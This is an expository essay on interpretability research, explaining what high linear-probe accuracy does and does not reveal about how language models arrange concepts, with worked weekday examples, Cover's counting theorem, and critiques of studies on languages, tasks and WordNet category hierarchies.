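# What Linear Probe Success Reveals About Concept Geometry

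## What probe accuracy measures, and which shapes it cannot tell apart

A linear probe is a linear classifier or linear regression trained to predict a property of a text from a neural network's internal state, while the network itself stays fixed. Probes help researchers find out which properties a language model's internal state carries, such as a word's part of speech, the language of a sentence, the year of an event, or the truth of a statement. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) trace the practice to Alain and Bengio, who reported in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of cats or dogs more and more easily from the deeper layers of vision models.

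Linear probes are quick to train and often succeed, but a probe can get the same score whether the classes sit along a line, around a circle or in unrelated clusters. It can also get that score by reading a different property that happens to correlate with the label. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network stores the concept along one direction, although researchers have often treated it as evidence of this.

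### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In most current models, this list has several thousand numbers. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so the activations from many sentences form a cloud of points. What a probe can read depends on how those points are arranged.

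Suppose a researcher wants a probe for the day of the week. They gather sentences that mention a day, run the model on them, and save the activation of the day's token at one layer, along with a label. They fit the probe on part of this data, the training set, and use the rest, the held-out set, only to score it.

The usual probe for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression. It computes a score z = w·h + b from the activation h, using a weight vector w and a constant b. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this score into a probability of "yes", and training chooses w and b to make the correct labels in the training set as probable as possible. The probe predicts "yes" wherever z is positive. Its boundary, where z = 0, is a hyperplane, which is a point in one dimension, a straight line in two, and a flat sheet in three. Two groups of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one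 group on each side.

With more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector and a constant for each class and computes one score per class, called a logit, as zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the probe predicts the class with the largest logit. A regression probe predicts a number, such as a year, as w·h + b. The usual measure of its performance is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean.

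Accuracy means little without a baseline. If the seven days of the week are equally common, a probe that always answers "not Thursday" is right 86% of the time.

Studies that use probes often also use principal component analysis and interventions. Principal component analysis uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two or three of these principal components gives a picture of the cloud they form. In an intervention, a researcher changes activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Steering is an intervention that adds a vector to the activations to move them towards a chosen value of a concept. A probe shows that an outside observer can recover a label from the activations, but researchers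 need interventions to test whether the model's own later layers use the same information.

### From a good score to a concept direction

A successful yes-or-no probe gives the researcher a high accuracy and a single vector, w. The researcher can easily assume that w is a concept direction, meaning a single line in activation space along which position tracks the concept's presence or amount.

The linear representation hypothesis, a general view of how language models store information, supports this step. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis in its historical form as two claims. The first is that all representations in pretrained language models lie along one-dimensional lines, and the second is that a model's state is a simple sparse sum of these representations. The paper disputes only the first.

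High probe accuracy shows only that a hyperplane separates nearly all held-out activations labeled "yes" from nearly all the others. It doesn't show how the points are arranged on each side. It also doesn't show whether moving along the probe direction w passes through intermediate amounts of the concept or through regions where no real activations fall.

### Seven days on a line, a circle and a simplex

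In an idealised layer, all the activations for Monday fall close to one point, all those for Tuesday close to another, and so on. The average activation for each day is its class mean. The clusters are small compared with the distances between them, so only the positions of the seven means matter. This example compares three possible arrangements of those means.

- **Line.** Monday sits at 1, Tuesday at 2, and so on to Sunday at 7, all along one direction.
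- **Circle.** The days sit at equal steps around a circle in a plane, with Sunday next to Monday.
- **Simplex.** The days sit at the corners of a simplex, the shape whose corners are as independent as possible: a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four. One way to build it is to give each day an axis of its own and place the day at 1 on that axis and at 0 on the others. The seven corners span six dimensions, because their coordinates always add up to 1.

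A seven-way softmax probe can be perfect on all three shapes. It can pick out Thursday in the middle of a line, even though a single linear function of position only rises or falls, because it compares seven such functions and chooses the largest. Suppose day k sits at position k, with Monday = 1, and its logit at position x is kx − k²/2. This logit equals x²/2 − (x − k)²/2. Since x²/2 is the same for every day, the nearest day has the largest logit. At x = 3.2, Tuesday scores 4.4, Wednesday 5.1 and Thursday 4.8, so the probe predicts Wednesday. The boundaries fall halfway between neighbouring days.

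The same method works in any number of dimensions. If μₖ is the mean of class k, the logit μₖ·h − |μₖ|²/2 is largest for the class whose mean is nearest to h. A softmax probe with these logits is perfect on the circle, the simplex, and any other arrangement of seven distinct, tight clusters, including a random one. A perfect seven-way score is therefore evidence that the model keeps the days apart, but it gives no information about how they are arranged.

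Probes that test one day against the rest behave differently. On the line, a hyperplane is a single threshold, so it can separate Monday or Sunday, at the ends, from the other days, but it cannot separate any of the five days between them. A probe for Thursday can do no better than always answering "no", which gives the 86% accuracy mentioned above but detects no Thursdays. On the circle, a straight line can cut off any single day, and on the simplex a hyperplane can do the same, so all seven probes succeed on both shapes.

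Distinguishing the circle from the simplex requires a label that groups non-consecutive days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the other four. If a straight line separated these groups on the circle, the chord from Monday to Wednesday would lie entirely on one side of it and the chord from Tuesday to Thursday entirely on the other. Those chords cross, so no such line exists. With this label, a linear probe on the circle or the line can classify at most five of the seven days correctly, or 71%, compared with 57% for always answering "no". On the simplex, a probe can classify all seven correctly with a weight of 1 on the axes for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, a weight of 0 on the others, and a threshold of one half.

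| Task | Line | Circle | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the day (seven-way softmax) | perfect | perfect | perfect |
| Saturday and Sunday against the rest | separable | separable | separable |
| Thursday against the rest | not separable | separable | separable |
| Sunday and Monday against the rest | not separable | separable | separable |
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the rest | not separable | not separable | separable |
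| Predict the day's number, 1 to 7 (R²) | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |

The last row shows how well a linear regression predicts the day's number. On the line, the number is the position itself, so R² is 1. On the circle, the best linear prediction reaches an R² of only about 0.66, because the number has to jump from 7 back to 1 between two neighbouring points. The simplex also gives an R² of 1, but this doesn't depend on the order of the days. The regression can put a weight of 1 on Monday's axis, 2 on Tuesday's and so on, and it would fit equally well if someone shuffled the seven numbers among the days. A researcher who saw only the R² of 1 could easily report a "time direction" that came entirely from the labels.

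The Monday, Wednesday and Friday probe on the simplex is the clearest warning, because it yields a perfect score and a simple weight vector for a grouping that nobody has reason to think the model uses. In this idealised setting, the principal components of the seven means would distinguish the shapes, since the means vary along one component for the line, two for the circle and six for the simplex. Real activations vary in many ways unrelated to the day, so tests that distinguish the shapes need more care. Clusters in a real model also overlap, which makes scores of 97% more typical than perfect ones, but a score of 97% is no more specific to one shape than a score of 100%.

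### Counting the labels that a hyperplane can realise

The pattern in the table is an instance of a general result about how many dichotomies of a set of points a hyperplane can realise. A dichotomy is a division of the points into two labelled groups. Seven points have 2⁷ = 128 dichotomies, counting a swap of the labels as a different dichotomy and including the two cases where one group is empty.

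Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the answer for points in general position, which means that they have no accidental alignments: no three on one straight line in a plane, no four on one flat sheet in three dimensions, and so on. (The underlying theorem is much older. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit it to Schläfli in the nineteenth century, and its two- and three-dimensional cases to Steiner in 1826.) For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of dichotomies that a hyperplane can realise is

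2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero if k exceeds n. Cover's basic formula covers hyperplanes through the origin, and there the sum stops one term earlier. A probe with a constant b is equivalent to a probe without one in a space with one extra coordinate that always equals 1, which accounts for the additional term.

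For the seven days the count comes to:

- line, d = 1: 2 × (1 + 6) = 14 of 128
- circle, d = 2: 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 of 128
- simplex, d = 6: 2 × (1 + 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 + 6 + 1) = 128 of 128

With the seven days on a line, a threshold can fall in any of six gaps, with the "yes" label on either side. That gives 12 dichotomies, and the two with an empty group bring the total to 14. On the circle, a straight line cuts off a run of neighbouring days. A run can start at any of seven days and have any of six lengths, which gives 42 dichotomies, or 44 with the same two added. Every dichotomy that works on the line also works on the circle. Another 30 work on the circle but not on the line, including Thursday alone and Sunday with Monday. The remaining 84 need an arrangement closer to a simplex.

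Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding points one at a time. Start with N points and all their realisable dichotomies, then add a new point. For some dichotomies, every hyperplane that separates the old points has the new point on the same side, so the old dichotomy extends in only one way. For others, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny shift of that hyperplane puts the new point in either group, and the old dichotomy extends in two ways. The dichotomies that extend in two ways are those that a hyperplane can realise while pinned to a given point. Pinning uses up one degree of freedom, so their number equals the count for N points in d − 1 dimensions. Writing L(N, d) for the count,

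L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1).

For the circle this gives 44 = 32 + 12. Applying the rule repeatedly, down to a single point with its two possible labels, produces the binomial coefficients in the formula.

The choice of d in the formula matters in practice. A real activation may have 4,096 numbers, and d = 4,096 would give 128 dichotomies for any seven points in general position, but seven points on a line are not in general position in such a large space. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, object that Cover's assumption hides this kind of structure, and they extend the theory to points with alignments. Their result for hyperplanes through the origin uses two quantities. The rank r is the number of dimensions that the points span as vectors. The Kruskal rank s is the largest number for which every set of s of these vectors is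 linearly independent. If r and s are equal, the count is Cover's count for s dimensions; if s is smaller than r, the count lies strictly between Cover's counts for s and r dimensions. With the extra coordinate of 1, r and s are both 2 for the seven days on a line, 3 for those on the circle and 7 for those on the simplex, which gives counts of 14, 44 and 128. The number of labellings that a probe can fit therefore depends on how the points are arranged, not on the width of the network.

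### Why a small set of points is always separable

When N is at most d + 1, the sum in Cover's formula includes every binomial coefficient, so the formula gives 2^N and a linear probe can realise every dichotomy. A probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are its d weights and one constant. Requiring it to output exactly +1 or −1 on each of N points gives N linear equations in those d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position and N is at most d + 1, the equations are independent, so they have a solution whatever the right-hand sides are. For the same reason, a linear probe can fit any regression targets on these points.

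At a width of 4,096, a probe can fit any binary labelling of 4,097 activations in general position. As the number of activations grows, the share of labellings it can fit falls gradually at first. Cover put the natural capacity of a linear classifier at two points per adjustable weight, at which half of all labellings are separable. The share falls steeply beyond that point. Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang (2013), in *Brains and pseudorandom generators*, show that Cover's count of separable labellings is an upper limit for any set of points, whether or not they are in general position. They use this to show that once the number of points exceeds twice the dimension by any fixed proportion, the chance that a random labelling is separable shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

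Many probing studies have fewer examples than the network has dimensions. Perfect training accuracy is then almost guaranteed, so it is worthless as evidence. Cover also showed that if there are no more training points than dimensions, a new point in general position with them can fall in either group, depending on which separating hyperplane is chosen, so the training labels alone don't determine its label.

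### What held-out data and control tasks rule out

Testing on held-out data detects this kind of memorisation. A probe that had fitted only chance patterns in its training examples would do no better than the baseline on new ones. High held-out accuracy means that the label is related to the activations in a way that extends beyond the training set.

All three weekday arrangements have such a regularity. A new sentence about Wednesday produces an activation in the Wednesday cluster, wherever that cluster lies, so a probe that learned the clusters will classify it correctly. On the simplex, even a probe for the Monday, Wednesday and Friday label reaches 100% accuracy on held-out sentences. The probe has in effect memorised one answer per day, and the held-out sentences contain no new days. Cover's count applies both to individual activations and to classes. For activations, N may run to thousands,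 and a good held-out score is informative. For classes, N is 7, and in a space of thousands of dimensions seven class means can easily be independent enough for a probe to separate any grouping of them.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity to help test whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every context. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

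A linear softmax probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could memorise far more. Even the linear probe learned arbitrary tags for a large vocabulary, and it could apply them correctly to new sentences because most of the words in those sentences had occurred in training.

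Hewitt and Liang also restricted the linear probe to a weight matrix of rank 10, so it could use only ten dimensions of the activation. Accuracy on the real tags fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%, while control accuracy fell to 64.0%. Forty-five classes at the corners of a full simplex would span 44 dimensions. The result shows that a probe can read the tags from far fewer dimensions, but not how they are arranged within those ten. Even the seven corners of a simplex project to distinct points on a single well-chosen line, and a probe can tell them apart there if the clusters are tight enough.

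Control tasks also have limits. They rest on the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task, so all success at it must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after an experiment in which a prompting-based probe ranked last on selectivity, although other tests in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The weekdays show another limit, because each label is a function of the word itself. If a control task shuffles the seven labels among the seven day names, a softmax probe that is perfect on the real labels is also perfect on the shuffled ones, whether the days form a line, a circle or a simplex. Selectivity is zero in every case, even though the model clearly distinguishes the days.

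Researchers still run such controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on labels shuffled across whole sequences stayed at their baselines, which was 50% in a task about parity, while the real probes on that task reached 99.97% or more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is a reasonable conclusion about presence, since a gap between 50% and 99.97% is very hard to explain by the probe's capacity alone. But the gap would be the same whether the yes-or-no label split a circle or a line in half.

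Probe accuracy can also stay level while the geometry changes. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model, evaluate 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step in writing. At each step, they measured how easily the activations for "true" and "false" separate, using manifold capacity, which is the number of classes (here two) divided by the smallest number of random dimensions in which the classes remain separable. This measure needs no trained classifier, an advantage when there are only 256 points in a space of far more dimensions. The capacity for each part of an expression rose sharply just before the model wrote that part's value, fell, then rose again less strongly when the next step required the value. Linear probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak had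 passed, so accuracy alone would have suggested a stable representation.

### Linearly readable and one-dimensional are different claims

A concept is linearly readable if some linear map turns activations into one or more numbers that determine the label. It is one-dimensional if a single number, the position along one line, is enough to determine the label. The weekdays are linearly readable in all three arrangements, but they are one-dimensional only when they lie on a line.

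Much of the confusion in the literature comes from the word "linear", which people have used to mean both that a feature lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace and that it lies along a single dimension. Engels and colleagues, who found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside real language models, address this ambiguity in a footnote. Their circles are linear in the first sense but not the second, because each lies in a flat subspace with more than one dimension. The title of their paper uses the second sense.

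They also define when a concept is irreducibly multi-dimensional, since any two unrelated quantities could otherwise count as one two-dimensional feature. They define a feature as a function from some set of inputs to a list of numbers. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They suggest latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent parts, and dog breed, with one axis for each breed, as an example of parts that are never active together. The weekday simplex is reducible under this definition because it amounts to seven one-dimensional features, one per day, of which exactly one is active at a time. A full circle cannot be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other (their squares add up to a constant) and no stretch of it lies along a straight line.

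The one-dimensional reading of the linear representation hypothesis fits the line, and it fits the simplex if each day of the week counts as a separate concept, but it does not fit the circle. Engels and colleagues instead propose a multi-dimensional reading, in which a model's state is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features that lie in subspaces nearly perpendicular to one another. A linear probe can succeed under either reading.

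Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, reach a compatible position from the architecture of transformers, the design behind current language models. Much of the communication inside a transformer passes through linear maps, and they argue that any feature such a map can read must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context. A single direction is the special case of a one-dimensional subspace. Because they assume linear readability, their argument cannot show that a given concept is readable. If the concept is readable, the argument implies only that it occupies such a subspace, which may have more than one dimension.

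Their experiment is more informative. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced the usual linear output layer with a small non-linear network. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy with its numbers scattered in no visible order, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the numbers formed a circle, and those were the runs in which the linear probe succeeded.

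Even when a concept has a single direction, the probe's weight vector may point in a different one. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which activations are sums of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each feature's value. If at most k of m features are active at once, the number of dimensions required to recover them grows in proportion to k log(m/k) with an unrestricted decoder, but nearly with the square of k with linear probes.

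A good probe for a feature can also point in a different direction from that feature's vector, because it has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to an activation for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The probe vector (1, −1) then detects "cat" perfectly, since its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. But it is 45 degrees away from the direction in which the model stores "cat". A researcher who mistook it for the concept direction and steered by adding it to the activations would raise "cat" by two units and lower "happy" by one, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

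## Languages, tasks and noun categories: classes without an order

Languages, tasks and kinds of animal have no natural order. As with the weekdays, a softmax probe can classify them perfectly however the classes are arranged. Two recent studies got nearly the same high score from such probes, but one interpreted it as evidence of a direction and the other as evidence of clusters.

### Five languages and eight tasks

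Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed six open-weight models for the language of a sentence. They used 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences in each of five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese). They trained a separate softmax probe on the activation of each sentence's last token at each of 268 layers. At layer 0, before any transformer block has run, the probes scored about 20% on average, which is chance for five languages. After the first block, they scored between 93% and nearly 100%, depending on the model.

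Kim and Lee report accuracy above 90% in every layer but the first, though their detailed results include exceptions. In GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, accuracy at the last layer averages 88.4%, and is only 59.2% for Chinese. They also trained a small neural network on the same activations, and it outperformed the linear probe by less than one percentage point on average. From this they concluded that the models store language as a "global directionality" rather than a complex non-linear pattern.

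Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied how the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent instructions, using eight tasks. Four of the tasks form two pairs that share the same queries. In one pair the model gives an adjective's comparative or its antonym, and in the other it gives an animal's typical colour or says whether the animal can fly. The team produced 200 rephrasings of each of these instructions and saved the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark, before the model had seen the query. A linear probe identified the task of held-out instructions with over 98% accuracy. They concluded that the tasks form linearly separable clusters, possibly in many dimensions.

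The two descriptions could be swapped and would fit the accuracies equally well, because a high score shows only that the model separates the classes. For the five languages, the probe's decisions depend on at most four dimensions. Adding the same vector to all five weight vectors changes every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the weight vectors matter, and these span at most four dimensions. The class means could lie along one line, at the corners of a four-dimensional simplex, or in some arrangement between these. Comparing the probe with a neural network can't distinguish these arrangements, since flat boundaries are enough to separate the classes in all of them.

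"Global" is a further claim that the accuracy doesn't support. Kim and Lee trained each layer's probe from scratch, so two probes that both score 99% may use different directions. To show that a direction persists, they would have needed to apply one layer's probe at another. The jump after layer 0 also has an ordinary explanation. At layer 0, the last token's activation contains no information about the words before it, and a full stop gives almost no clue to a sentence's language. Attention, which moves information between tokens, first brings in the other words in the first block.

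Kim and Lee ran one test that goes beyond accuracy. They compared the probe's weight vectors with the vectors of the tokens in the model's output vocabulary, assigned each token to the language with the most similar weight vector, and checked what percentage of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. In models trained mostly on English, 69% of the tokens assigned to English were English, but only 3.9% of those assigned to Chinese were Chinese. In models with more Chinese in their training data, the figure for Chinese was 16.4%. For Spanish, French and German, it was below 2% in both groups of models. Kim and Lee infer that the language directions reflect a deeper structure shaped by the training data. But they identified a token's language from its script and accented letters, which would probably miss an unaccented French word such as "maison". Also, a good probe's weight vector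 need not resemble the vectors of the class it detects, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' plot of the activations supports their description better than the 98% does. They made it with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that spread the classes apart most relative to the spread within each class. The tasks formed visible clusters, but no straight lines separated them in two dimensions. If all the tasks sat in tight groups along one line, this method should have found that line. Eight corners of a simplex span seven dimensions, so clusters at those corners can easily overlap in a two-dimensional plot.

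They also tested whether the model uses these activations. They gave it only the query, preceded by a filler token, and replaced the filler's activation at one or two layers with the activation saved from the end of the instruction. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. When the task was to say whether an animal can fly, replacing the activations at layers 3 and 7 together worked far better than replacing either alone. Across tasks, the joint effect of two layers was reliably larger than the sum of their separate effects. A linear probe can therefore identify the task even though later computation combines the layers non-additively.

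### How "is an animal" becomes a vector with a length

Neither study set out to predict which shape the classes should form. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make such a prediction for the last step of a language model, which is itself a linear softmax classifier. Each token in the vocabulary has a weight vector, called its unembedding vector, and the model computes next-token probabilities from the dot products between these vectors and its final activation.

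Earlier work by some of the same researchers covered concepts with two opposed values. For male and female, one can take the difference between the unembedding vectors of pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". "Is an animal" has no such pairs, because no word means the same as "dog" with only the animal part taken away.

Park and colleagues therefore define a concept's vector by the effect of steering with it. A vector v represents "is an animal" if adding it to any final activation makes an animal word more likely and changes nothing else. It must not affect concepts that can vary freely alongside this one, such as the language of the output, or choices within the category, such as the odds of a mammal against a bird.

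This definition fixes the length of v as well as its direction. If g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, adding v to the activation changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·g(y₁) − v·g(y₀).

- If the tokens are "cat" and "dog", the odds must not change, so both have the same dot product with v. The same goes for every pair of animals, and for every pair of words that are not animals.
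- If the tokens are "dog" and "piano", the odds of "dog" must rise, so the animals' shared value is higher than the others'.
- Moving the origin of the space sets the lower value to 0. With v scaled to length 1, the animals then have some positive value b.

Park and colleagues give the vector this length b. In the idealised theory, every animal word then projects exactly onto the tip of the vector and every other word onto the origin, so a cat is as much an animal as a dog is. In a trained model, they expect the words to scatter around these two points, with a spread that is small compared with b.

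Because the vectors have lengths, they can be added and subtracted, so the contrast between mammal and bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A categorical concept such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} is represented as a polytope, a flat-sided solid with the vector for each value at a corner.

The polytope has to be a simplex when the model can produce every possible set of probabilities for a category's values, for example 70% mammal, 20% bird and 10% fish. If the three vectors lay on one line, no step along that line could make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. If they form a triangle, a step towards the fish corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, makes "fish" more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. The same argument works for any number of values. It only requires the corners to be independent, so the sides of this simplex can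 have different lengths, unlike those of the weekday simplex.

Training also gives a reason to expect this shape. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, the finding that the classes in a trained classification network converge to the corners of a simplex at its last layer. Later theory extended the result to language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification.

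### Why a parent category is perpendicular to the differences inside it

Categories also form a hierarchy. Dogs are mammals, and mammals are animals. Adding the animal vector must leave the odds of mammal against bird unchanged, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors.

The animal vector is also perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. That difference has one fixed dot product with all mammals, a lower one with all other animals, and 0 with everything else, so adding it to an activation makes mammals more likely relative to other animals. The animal vector must not affect the relative likelihood of different animals, so it is perpendicular to the difference. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it, and the dog vector is the mammal vector plus a vector perpendicular to the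 mammal vector.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembedding vectors, which means they subtract the average vector and then stretch and squeeze the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. Their theory uses an inner product in which freely variable concepts are perpendicular, and whitening is their estimate of it. When they only subtracted the average, the predicted right angles did not appear.

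### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, an open-weight model with 2,048-dimensional activations. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to estimate a vector for each category from 70% of its words, and kept the other 30% for testing.

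The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for all other words. In most categories, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. The team then shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "mammal" became an arbitrary list of vectors. Held-out members now scored near 0, which shows that arbitrary categories do not generalise in this test.

They also measured the effect of adding a vector to the activation. Adding the contrast from plant to animal shifted the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but shifted those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Two other pairs of categories gave similar results. These results are weaker evidence about how the model works in use than they may seem, because at the last step the shift is just the dot product of the added vector with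 the difference between two token vectors. It is the same for every text, and no later layer is involved. The team also used all of a category's words for these estimates, with none held out.

To test for right angles, they computed the cosine between the parent vector and the vector from parent to child. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. Results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were much the same.

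### Feelings, nonsense and random vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that such results are ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"](). They reran the original code on categories where they thought the pattern should be absent. In a set of emotion words, the plots showed the vectors for joy and sadness at close to a right angle, although one would expect opposite emotions to point in roughly opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, also appeared to be perpendicular and formed a simplex. Animal categories did the same in an untrained unembedding matrix filled with random numbers.

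In a high-dimensional space, nearly every pair of random directions is nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions is a sum of n terms, each as likely to be negative as positive and each with a variance of 1/n². The sum therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/n, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√n. For Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.022, which corresponds to an angle within a degree or two of 90.

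Whitening removes much of what makes real token vectors differ from random ones. Tokens resemble one another when they vary together along a few dominant directions, and whitening shrinks those directions to the same scale as the others. Golechha and colleagues point out that whitening could make all the tokens exactly perpendicular if the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so in practice its whitened tokens are only approximately perpendicular.

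Made-up categories then pass the test. Golechha and colleagues use a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs", and a alone to be a "lant". Take the mean (a + b + c)/3 as the blegg vector. (Their post prints the sum without dividing by three, and with the sum the first of the relations below fails.)

- The dot product of lant and blegg is 1/3.
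- The dot product of blegg with itself is 3/9, which is also 1/3.
- So the dot product of blegg with lant minus blegg is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Although the hierarchy is meaningless, the parent is perpendicular to the refinement because the child's token is also one of the parent's tokens. In an appendix, Park and colleagues derive the same result for categories of any size.

The simplex is even easier to get. A polytope with k corners lies in a flat piece of the space with at most k − 1 dimensions, and when k is much smaller than n, a further random vector has essentially no chance of falling inside it. Each new category therefore adds a new corner. We should expect four category vectors in 2,048 dimensions to form a tetrahedron, just as three random points on a sheet of paper almost always form a triangle. The same independence between points lets a linear probe fit any labelling of a small set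 of them.

### What the controls can separate

Park agreed in a comment on the post that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and the second version added several. He also noted that the emotion plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, with no estimate for joy. When he estimated joy and sadness from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the 0.022 typical of random directions. The two vectors are therefore neither opposite nor perpendicular. Under the theory, two kinds of emotion should share a component.

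One baseline replaces each category's true parent with a random one. The cosine then moves far from 0, which Park takes as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the result. The arithmetic supports him on this point. If p and c are unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71, because c − p includes −p. For the cosine to be 0, the dot product of c and p must equal p's squared length. Shared words produce that overlap, as in the blegg example, while random directions don't. Indeed, when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors but kept the word lists, the right angles between parents and refinements remained.

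They then broke the inclusion by drawing 70% of the words separately for every category, so only about 70% of the words used for a child's vector were also used for its parent's. For shuffled vectors, the overlap should fall short by 30%, and if the parent has twice as many words as the child, the cosine should be about −0.24. The paper reports −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, but the cosine stayed near 0 for the real ones. Words for mammals evidently resemble other words for animals, so the estimates agree even when the samples differ.

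This answers the claim that random vectors would do the same, but a weaker version of the objection remains. In the whitened space, the estimated vectors are close to category means. If child categories divide up a parent's words, the children's deviations from the parent's mean cancel when weighted by size, whatever the geometry. Their weighted average dot product with the parent is then 0, and only the scatter of individual categories around 0 is informative. So a near-zero cosine is poor evidence for a hierarchy by itself.

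Two other measurements in the paper are better at separating real categories from random ones. The first is the projection of held-out words, which is near 1 for real categories and near 0 for shuffled ones. The second is the similarity between sibling categories. Mammal and bird have clearly similar vectors in Gemma, and categories close together in WordNet generally have a high cosine similarity. After shuffling, the vectors of siblings are nearly perpendicular, as those of tokens a and b are in the blegg example.

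Park nearly concedes the point about the simplex in his reply. He says the contribution is the definition of vectors with lengths, from which polytopes follow, and that the stronger prediction is that each category's words should cluster at its corner. In practice they are somewhat dispersed. A picture of a tetrahedron with a category at each corner is therefore weak evidence unless new words also land at the right corners.

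Neither side has changed its general view. *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, still presents orthogonality as the way language models encode hierarchy. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that word vectors contain the "is a" relations. It estimates directions for attributes and counts one concept as a kind of another if the first projects strongly onto the second's attributes. Compared with WordNet, this method reached F1 scores of up to 77.1 for animals in LLaMA and 75.6 for foods in Gemma, on a scale to 100 that accounts for both missed and false relations. It consistently beat both a method based on category averages and a random baseline.

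### Hierarchies in the middle layers

All of this applies only to vectors at the output and to concepts that a single token can name. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They built hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the relations that the model answered correctly.

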